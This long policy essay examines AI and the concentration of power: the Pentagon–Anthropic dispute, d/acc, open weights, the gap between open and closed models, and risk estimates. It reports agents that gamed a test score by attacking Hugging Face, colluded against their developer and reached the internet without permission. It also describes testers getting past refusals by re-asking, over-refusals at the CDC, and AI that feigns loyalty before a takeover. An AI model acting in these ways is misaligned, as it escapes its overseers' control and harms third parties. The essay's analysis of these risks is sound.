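On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology,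 and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The government's case begins with democratic authority, since voters choose the president and did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and a commander does have reason to distrust equipment whose maker may object to how he uses it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for permission to exceed a limit. The government also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and that an Anthropic executive had asked questions about Claude's use in a military operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the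 conservative America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that courts should give more weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

Michael went further in the memo that justified the designation, describing Claude as a hostile supplier's black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. This is close to the fear of secret loyalties, in this case to Anthropic's leaders.

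Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model the department is already using. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The refusals at the disease agency came from a commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. Amodei had told the department he did not object to the military operation. Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

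On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under a separate procurement law from 2018. Two of its three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Anthropic. They reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the law depended on what a supplier does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant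 to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product is not such a threat. The ruling applies to defence work and does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

The courts agree more about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin found that Anthropic can't access or change a model after delivery, and the appeals judges emphasised that it decides how to train the next one. How much that control over training matters depends on whether the department's tests would detect an unwelcome change.

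The dispute had not ended by late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

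The dispute shows a government pressing for AI that its supplier cannot limit, and using severe penalties when the supplier refused. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Officials asked only for lawful uses, however, and nobody has shown that they wanted Claude for a coup. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, one company's refusal would change little except which model the army used. People who fear company leaders more could conclude instead that a private executive tried to settle a question about surveillance and war that belongs to elected lawmakers.

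### Would the AI obey?

Every plot described above needs AI that does what the plotters want. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that plotters cannot get this, at least from superintelligence, and would be handing power to the AI. Forethought's researchers accept part of this argument. Few people would risk a coup with obviously misaligned AI systems, but a coup might succeed for a while with systems that only pretended to be loyal, until they took power for themselves. That would still be a catastrophe, but preventing it would require addressing misalignment as well as human ambition.

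Some plots to seize power require much more obedient AI than others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a test score in ways their developer had not intended, and a conspirator who relied on similar agents might be exposed before he began. Surveillance and propaganda are a slower route to power, but they can work despite far more errors. A surveillance system that wrongly flags many loyal citizens can still frighten disloyal ones, and nobody needs to trust it with a weapon. The argument for putting captured or authoritarian overseers first is therefore strongest for AI that is capable enough to replace officials and reliable enough to follow routine orders.

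### Rival states, courts and factions

A plotter with obedient AI would still have opponents. Other countries could threaten war, sabotage his data centres or shelter his critics, and he could dominate them only if his country were far ahead of them. But free countries have long lived alongside dictatorships, so foreign rivals are more likely to limit how far his rule spreads than to prevent it from starting.

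Courts can act quickly. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. Conflict is also when armies are most likely to deploy AI without proper safeguards. Courts rely on officials to carry out their orders, so they would protect people much better before a government automates its workforce than afterwards.

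Rival factions may be the strongest obstacle to a coup. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal to democratic institutions. That expectation would not stop a few robot battalions, but the human units around them might fight back, especially if the machines obviously served one man. Generals, ministers and companies with AI of their own could join those units. A plotter's chances would depend on how much of the army was automated and whether one supplier had provided all the automated forces.

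## What do advocates of decentralised defence and open models propose instead?

Someone plotting to seize power would find it harder if their opponents had capable AI and strong defences of their own. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technologies that do not concentrate power. Advocates of open-weight models want AI developers to publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through society and would rather help institutions withstand its misuse than restrict access to it.

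These positions differ, though people often conflate them because they all reject a single controller. Buterin takes AI takeover seriously and doesn't think that spreading powerful AI is enough to prevent it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor consider takeover too speculative to build policy around. Many of the companies that support open weights mainly want competition and cheaper models.

### Buterin's two tests

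Buterin calls his programme d/acc, where "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other words, and "acc" for "acceleration". In *d/acc*, written a year after his first essay on the idea, Buterin (2025) in effect asks whether a technology helps people protect themselves more than it helps others attack them, and whether it does so without giving more power to a central authority.

He illustrates both tests with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Most people rely on filtered indoor air, and a software update lets their pocket air testers detect the new virus. Any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. These precautions and the filters end the outbreak within two months. An air filter passes the first test because it works against many diseases and is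 useless as a weapon. It passes the second because a school can install one without disclosing who is in the room.

In cybersecurity, Buterin favours formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a fault in it cannot spread. For public information, he likes two tools that don't need an official to decide what is true. Community Notes lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts, and prediction markets let people bet on events, with the prices serving as forecasts.

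Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon might pass the first test but would fail the second. Giving everyone every powerful technology would pass the second but fail the first. Buterin thinks this policy might prevent one group's dictatorship but offers no good way to stop AI systems from disempowering humanity as a whole. He also rejects a general slowdown, because he thinks delay does harm and whoever cheats gets ahead, though he grants that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far.

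Buterin expects that where attack is easy, there will be either repeated catastrophes or someone who offers protection and never gives up the power that comes with it. Better defences therefore also protect people against tyranny, because they have less need for such a protector.

### Why Buterin distrusts a single controller

In his 2023 essay, quoted by the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, Buterin complained that too many plans to save the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hope that they use it wisely. He thinks central authorities often cause the disasters they are supposed to prevent, and his main example is Covid. He argues that governments had funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. The first claim remains disputed. The second is better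 evidence for his view, since one body's mistake could mislead many countries at once.

Buterin expects that if a superintelligence leads to disaster, a military will most likely be responsible. Safety laws usually exempt the armed forces of the country that passes them, so an overseer could restrain everyone except those forces.

Buterin prefers legal liability to licensing. Users, developers and companies that offer AI as a service would pay for the damage their AI caused. More unusually, he would also hold liable anyone whose equipment an AI took over while causing a catastrophe. This seems harsh on, say, a hospital with badly protected servers, but it would give the hospital a reason to secure them without inspections. Buterin admits that liability would not restrain armies. It also depends on someone being able to pay, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of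 people. If liability proved too weak, he would accept a way to pause most of the world's industrial AI chips for a year or two.

### Where attack is cheaper than defence

d/acc works only if defenders can keep up at a price they can afford. In software they often can, because copying a fix costs almost nothing once somebody has written it. But every user has to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one who hasn't. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises an October 2026 experiment with fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A user had to click only once for an attack to succeed. A published fix shows attackers where the hole is, so the obvious remedy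 is to get updates to users faster.

Biology may be worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in a July 2026 statement for the company that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid vaccines.

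Buterin proposes building defences that work before anyone has identified the virus. Air filters and ventilation can already be in place when an attack begins, and they could slow an outbreak while laboratories make a vaccine. This is a good reply for airborne diseases, and the equipment would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if the AI threat turned out to be small. But somebody has to pay for clean air in millions of buildings. Buterin acknowledges that much of the work d/acc needs has no natural business model, and he has spent years designing ways for communities to fund it. A government could pay for all of it much sooner, and buying air filters would give the government far less power than licensing AI would.

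The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that his plan may take too long. Critics told him it would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that human-level AI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. He accepts that better defences might not be ready by then, so he treats liability and a pause as ways to gain time. He does not claim that either would be enough for long, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

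### The case for publishing weights

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if AI becomes extremely powerful, restricting full access to it could make a few companies more powerful than any state. He reasons that no developer can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee that a computer will never send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore limit the public to a narrow service such as a chatbot. Employees of the company that runs the service can still use the whole model, study its workings and use it to build a better one.

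He expects people who want power to respond by stealing weights, bribing employees or getting themselves appointed to the companies and agencies in charge. A licensing board would be a particularly attractive target, since it would decide who could build the most powerful technology on earth. This is the argument about capture from the Soviet nuclear briefcases, applied to AI. If a model has been published, a faction gains less by seizing the developer's offices, because it cannot take the model away from those who already have copies.

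Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that if people get most of their news and advice through AI assistants, those assistants should not come from a handful of companies, for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on.

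Powerful companies backed these arguments in 2026, when American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. An industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in open ones. Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed even though they mostly sell closed models. Nvidia, which also signed, has a commercial interest because it sells chips to people who run either kind of model. Anthropic, which did not sign, also has a commercial interest because it sells closed models.

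Publishing a model's weights would guard against some of the abuses that people fear from overseers. If a newspaper, court or opposition party already ran the model on its own machines, the supplier could not quietly alter it or cut off access. Outside researchers could also search the model for a secret loyalty, though they might not find it.

Governments can also download open weights. The US Defense Department spent months trying to remove two restrictions from Claude. With an open-weight model, it would have had no supplier to negotiate with. An official could use such a model to monitor critics on government computers without any company finding out. Open models weaken a company that wants to control everyone else's AI much more than they weaken a state with its own data centres, and they may even help the state.

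### Weights that nobody can recall

When a company runs a closed model, it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses these options permanently once it publishes the weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Developers can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

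The industry letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its main reply is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The July attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for this, since the company used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The attackers were closed models that OpenAI was testing, so keeping their weights private had not prevented the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, claims that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article answers that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face employs some of the world's best AI engineers, so its experience is weak evidence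 that a hospital could defend itself in the same way.

Attackers have also begun to use open models. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Howard also replies that governments should regulate how people use a model rather than how they develop it. Governments could require disclosure and audits when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA. Securing every DNA printer would take a lot of work, but it would be less work and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. He argues that limits on training would eventually require surveillance of personal computers, because people could link them over the internet to train a model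 together. Scher and colleagues share that worry.

Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model can do harm only when someone uses it. This part of his argument became less convincing in 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission during training and attacked another company during an internal test. Howard could count training and testing as use, but a rule about use would then have to cover what happens inside the laboratory.

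In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the writer Scott Alexander defends waiting before seeking a ban on open models. He expects criminals to misuse open models, and thinks governments will then ban them long before hacking brings down the internet. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but most past attempts killed nobody. He reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack will probably come first and prompt a ban. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would fail and use up political goodwill that people worried about superintelligence need for other purposes.

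Such a ban would stop developers from publishing the next model, but the one used in the attack would remain on thousands of machines. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the model behind the first serious incident cannot also cause a much worse one. Alexander acknowledges that because bioterrorists are rare and AI improves fast, there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A panicked legislature might also write the sweeping controls that supporters of open models fear, with less care than it would take today.

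Amodei doesn't want a ban either. He points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not stop criminals from using them. He would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger China too. The effect on open models would depend on how strict the tests were. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If testers failed models for having those abilities, they could block the open release of most of the models that matter.

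### What a gap of months is worth

Open models have so far stayed close behind closed ones. Epoch AI measured the gap with an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the earlier model. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore a low estimate of the gap. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones.

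Hacking ability matters most for the argument about attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of relative skill than of what an attacker could do to a well-guarded company.

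The gap may have stopped shrinking. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would make similar jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. On 16 October Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

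The lag between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the closed models time to prepare. Those who need longer than the lag to protect themselves are exposed for the difference. If closed models gain a dangerous ability six months before open ones do, a software company that needs two months is safe, a hospital that needs eighteen months is exposed for a year, and a country that needs three years to develop and distribute a vaccine is exposed for two and a half years.

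The calculation also assumes that defenders can use the closed model. Its developer decides which defenders get access, and may reasonably prefer a few large security firms to a small-town hospital. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work with the most advanced AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, so he does not want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies. More defenders could then prepare, though somebody would still have to run the commons and decide who could join.

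A short gap between the best AI models and open ones can somewhat reassure people who fear abusive overseers. If a company or government misused its control of the best AI, its opponents could soon get something nearly as good. This would be less reassuring if AI research sped up as sharply as Forethought's researchers fear. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private, and Epoch can measure only models with enough public test results. Someone who downloads an equally capable model still needs chips to run it, and a government with a million chips can run far more copies than a protest group with ten.

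Open models also depend on the companies that publish them. Amodei says Chinese developers stay within a few months of the best American models partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. That method would stop working if the leading companies stopped selling access to their best models. Publishers may also change their minds about releasing weights. In August Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights until it had finished its safety work. By October Epoch ranked it the best open-weight model for hacking. Nobody can take back weights that companies have already published, but the companies are free to withhold the next set.

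### Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

Some supporters of decentralisation hope that having many AI systems would protect people from any one of them, much as rival companies or branches of government keep each other in check. If one system tried to take over, the others would have reason to stop it. This hope is most plausible when at least some of the systems reliably serve people and have enough computing power to resist.

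If all the AI systems are misaligned, their rivalry may not help us. Systems with different aims could agree to divide resources among themselves and leave people out. They could also fight, which might destroy the farms and power stations that people need even if no system aimed to harm anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they all came from one company. Systems from rival developers might trust one another less and find it harder to cooperate.

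Alexander fairly replies that nobody knows how to align the most advanced closed models either, so restricting open models does not make the most advanced systems trustworthy. If a company does manage to align its best model, he argues, that model will have about six months to warn people and prepare before an open model catches up. If no company does, the first dangerous system will probably be closed, and banning open weights would have done little to prevent it. Open weights add most to the risk of takeover in the intermediate case, where careful developers can keep powerful AI under control but careless users cannot.

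d/acc depends less than open weights on AI systems restraining one another. Buterin lists the ways in which an AI might take over, such as hacking computers, releasing a plague or persuading people to trust it, and matches each with a defence. Secure software would resist an attack whether it came from one AI or an alliance of them. Even so, a superintelligence might find a route that isn't on his list, and defences would do little against systems to which people had voluntarily handed over their companies and armies.

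### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that AI methods improve faster than developers can turn them into useful products, and that organisations take longer still to change how they work to use those products. A model might pass a medical examination years before hospitals trust it with patients. They expect the largest effects to take decades, and think people can remain in control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

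They therefore oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, arguing that such policies are hard to enforce for long and create single points of failure. They also think a model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. A model drafting a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can detect thousands of suspicious messages and a bank can delay a strange payment. They call the alternative resilience, which means preparing institutions to limit the damage and recover when something goes wrong.

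Buterin wants a deliberate rush to build defences because AI might become dangerous within a few years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think existing institutions will usually have time to adapt. They also think that drastic controls designed for superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Many of their measures would be useful even if their view of AI is wrong. For example, a bank would still benefit from being able to stop fraudulent payments.

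However, the slow adoption of AI across society that reassures these advocates could leave defenders exposed, because an attack requires only one capable group to adopt it quickly. A hospital may take years to replace old machines, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. A criminal gang has no regulator and can start using a new model the day it is published.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that attackers have practical problems too. Someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, skill and a place to work, and criminals with a powerful hacking tool still have to turn stolen access into money. They also point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more, since a company can search its own code before releasing it. In the Firefox experiment, the developers had already found and fixed the flaws, so the result doesn't refute this.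 The danger came from the delay before the fixes reached users, and a software company can shorten that delay without controlling who has AI.

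## How likely is each risk, and can the estimates be compared?

Buterin recommends different policies from Narayanan and Kapoor largely because he expects AI to become dangerous sooner. In the wider dispute, too, someone who thinks AI takeover is likely and dictatorship unlikely will accept controls that someone with the opposite view would refuse. Researchers have published estimates for several versions of both risks, but most of these estimates address different questions.

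### The published estimates

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, whose *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median rose to 10 per cent in the 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

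Some prominent researchers go higher. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three researchers' personal estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, says it is more than 10 per cent, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI says 70 per cent.

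Two estimates of the risk of human takeover each come from one person. Caplan's 5 per cent is for a totalitarian world government. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the Forethought researchers who wrote about such coups, put the risk of one in the United States at about 10 per cent. He called the number "very made up" and gave roughly the same figure for AI takeover.

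In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts about both misalignment and concentrated power. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their figures after reading one another's reasons. Saeri and colleagues also cite a Forecasting Research Institute tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent.

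| Source | Date | Who answered | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 2008 | One economist | A totalitarian world government emerges and lasts a thousand years | Emerges within 1,000 years | 5% |
| Forecasting tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues | Published 2023 | Tournament forecasters | AI causes human extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
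| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 655 other AI researchers | The same | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 661 other AI researchers | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | None given | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
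| Davidson, on AXRP | 2025 | One researcher | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | About 10% |
| Davidson, on AXRP | 2025 | One researcher | AI takeover | None given | About 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Experts on this risk | Catastrophe from AI misalignment | 2025–2030 | About 17%, or 9% with more safeguards |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Experts on this risk | Catastrophe from power centralisation | 2025–2030 | 18%, or 11% with more safeguards |
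| Hinton, in International Business Times | September 2026 | One researcher | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Hubinger, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* | 2026 | One researcher | Human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Irving, in the same work | 2026 | One researcher | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams, in the same work | 2026 | One researcher | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 70% |

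None of these figures is an estimate of the risk that overseers will abuse AI control infrastructure. The coup Davidson describes might involve capturing the power to shut AI systems down, but it might equally involve an army of obedient robots and no control infrastructure. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern was warranted about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, but did not ask for a probability.

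### Different events and time spans

The 17 and 18 per cent from Saeri's panel may be less comparable than they look, even though they come from one study with one definition of catastrophe. That definition covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, yet the same category includes authoritarian lock-in, which Saeri and colleagues concede might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their "power centralisation" is also much broader than a coup, because it includes AI-driven concentration of wealth that increases inequality. An expert could therefore give it a high probability while picturing a few very rich companies in a functioning democracy.

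Forecasters give much lower estimates when catastrophe is defined more strictly. Saeri and colleagues mention tournaments that used thresholds such as 800 million deaths, in which estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

The AI Impacts question has a different problem. Respondents might reasonably count a permanent world dictatorship run with AI as "disempowerment of the human species", along with AI takeover, since nearly everyone would have lost power for good. People often quote the median answer as the probability of losing control to AI, but it may also include some of the risk of dictatorship.

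Both risks also have minor forms that are close to certain. The FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King in the 1960s, and over several decades some official will surely misuse whatever monitoring of AI a government builds. Misaligned AI has already attacked a company. A fair comparison has to match forms of similar severity, because comparing the routine form of one risk with the worst form of the other can easily make either side look alarmist.

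The estimates are even harder to compare because they cover different time spans, and few people think the danger is the same every year. If it were, Hinton's 10 per cent in a decade would amount to about 65 per cent in a century. The tournament's 3 per cent in a century would be about 0.3 per cent in a decade, less than a thirtieth of Hinton's figure. Caplan's 5 per cent in a thousand years would be about 0.5 per cent in a century. But someone who expects the critical period to come when AI first surpasses us might give almost the same answer for ten years as for a hundred.

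An estimate with a deadline also depends on when AI arrives. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate covered the next hundred years, although he thought there was a substantial chance that human-level AI would come later. Two people who agree about how dangerous such a system would be could therefore publish different numbers because they expect it at different times. Williams's 70 per cent also assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so he could consistently give a far lower figure for a world with either.

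### Respondents and wording

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much estimates depend on who answers. The researchers asked the audience at an event at Harvard almost the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, about ten times the AI researchers' median. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys, but people who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

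The AI researchers who answer surveys are a selected group too. About 15 per cent of those whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and Portfolio gives a response rate of 10 per cent for the following round. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample included too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the journals and conferences it used to find researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that surveys of researchers include too many who are optimistic about their own field, which would be the opposite of the Harvard case.

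Even experts on AI disagree widely about its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The paper also found that many AI experts had little familiarity with the basic ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. They may have learned something the others missed, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

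Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different people to two questions about extinction, and the wording affected the answers. The median probability was 10 per cent for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, but 5 per cent for extinction caused by AI advances. The first event is a case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a way in which things could go wrong probably made extinction easier to imagine. The same thing could easily happen with questions about coups, where a vivid story about robot soldiers might raise the estimates without giving anyone new evidence.

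The effect can be enormous among non-specialists. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the researchers had first shown them the odds of some rare events.

In the 2024 survey, roughly 70 per cent of respondents thought that authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 per cent said this of powerful AI with misaligned goals. People who fear overseers more than AI might prefer to cite these figures, but Grace and colleagues warn that their data cannot show whether a scenario worried respondents because they thought it likely or because it would be disastrous. Authoritarian governments already use AI to watch their citizens, and a researcher can be highly concerned about that without expecting it to become permanent or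 to spread to her own country.

### What the history of coups can show

An estimate of the risk of human takeover can at least start from the number of past coups, which political scientists can count. On AXRP, Davidson distinguished coups by soldiers from "executive coups", in which a head of state removes the checks on his own power until none is left. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, and executive coups are rare but less so. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson also cited Hungary, whose government had removed checks on its power step by step. Coups by companies have little precedent beyond cases such as the American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poorer country to protect its interests.

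Even a record with no coups would leave the risk uncertain. Suppose thirty mature democracies had each gone fifty years without a successful military coup, for a total of 1,500 country-years. A standard statistical rule, which divides three by the number of trials, would put each country's yearly risk below 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows a risk of up to about 2 per cent over a decade. The calculation also assumes that the countries are alike and that the future will resemble the past, and advanced AI would undermine the second assumption.

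Davidson's explanation of why coups succeed relies on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades, so most try to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. If the announcement is believable, a tenth of the army can be enough for a coup, because soldiers who dislike it will still go along with it, each thinking the others already have.

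Soldiers' expectations of one another normally protect democracies, but automated forces would not depend on those expectations. Davidson thinks a plotter might succeed if 10 per cent of such forces were secretly loyal to him and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. AI would also help him govern afterwards. In Ghana, officers who had seized power eventually handed it back to a more democratic government because so many people stopped cooperating with them. A regime that had replaced the people who stopped cooperating with machines could have held out longer.

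So the historical rate is probably too low for a state that has automated its army and civil service, but it may be about right for one that hasn't. Automation could reduce the rate if designers were careful. Davidson suggests putting two companies' systems in each military robot, one to control it and one that can shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both.

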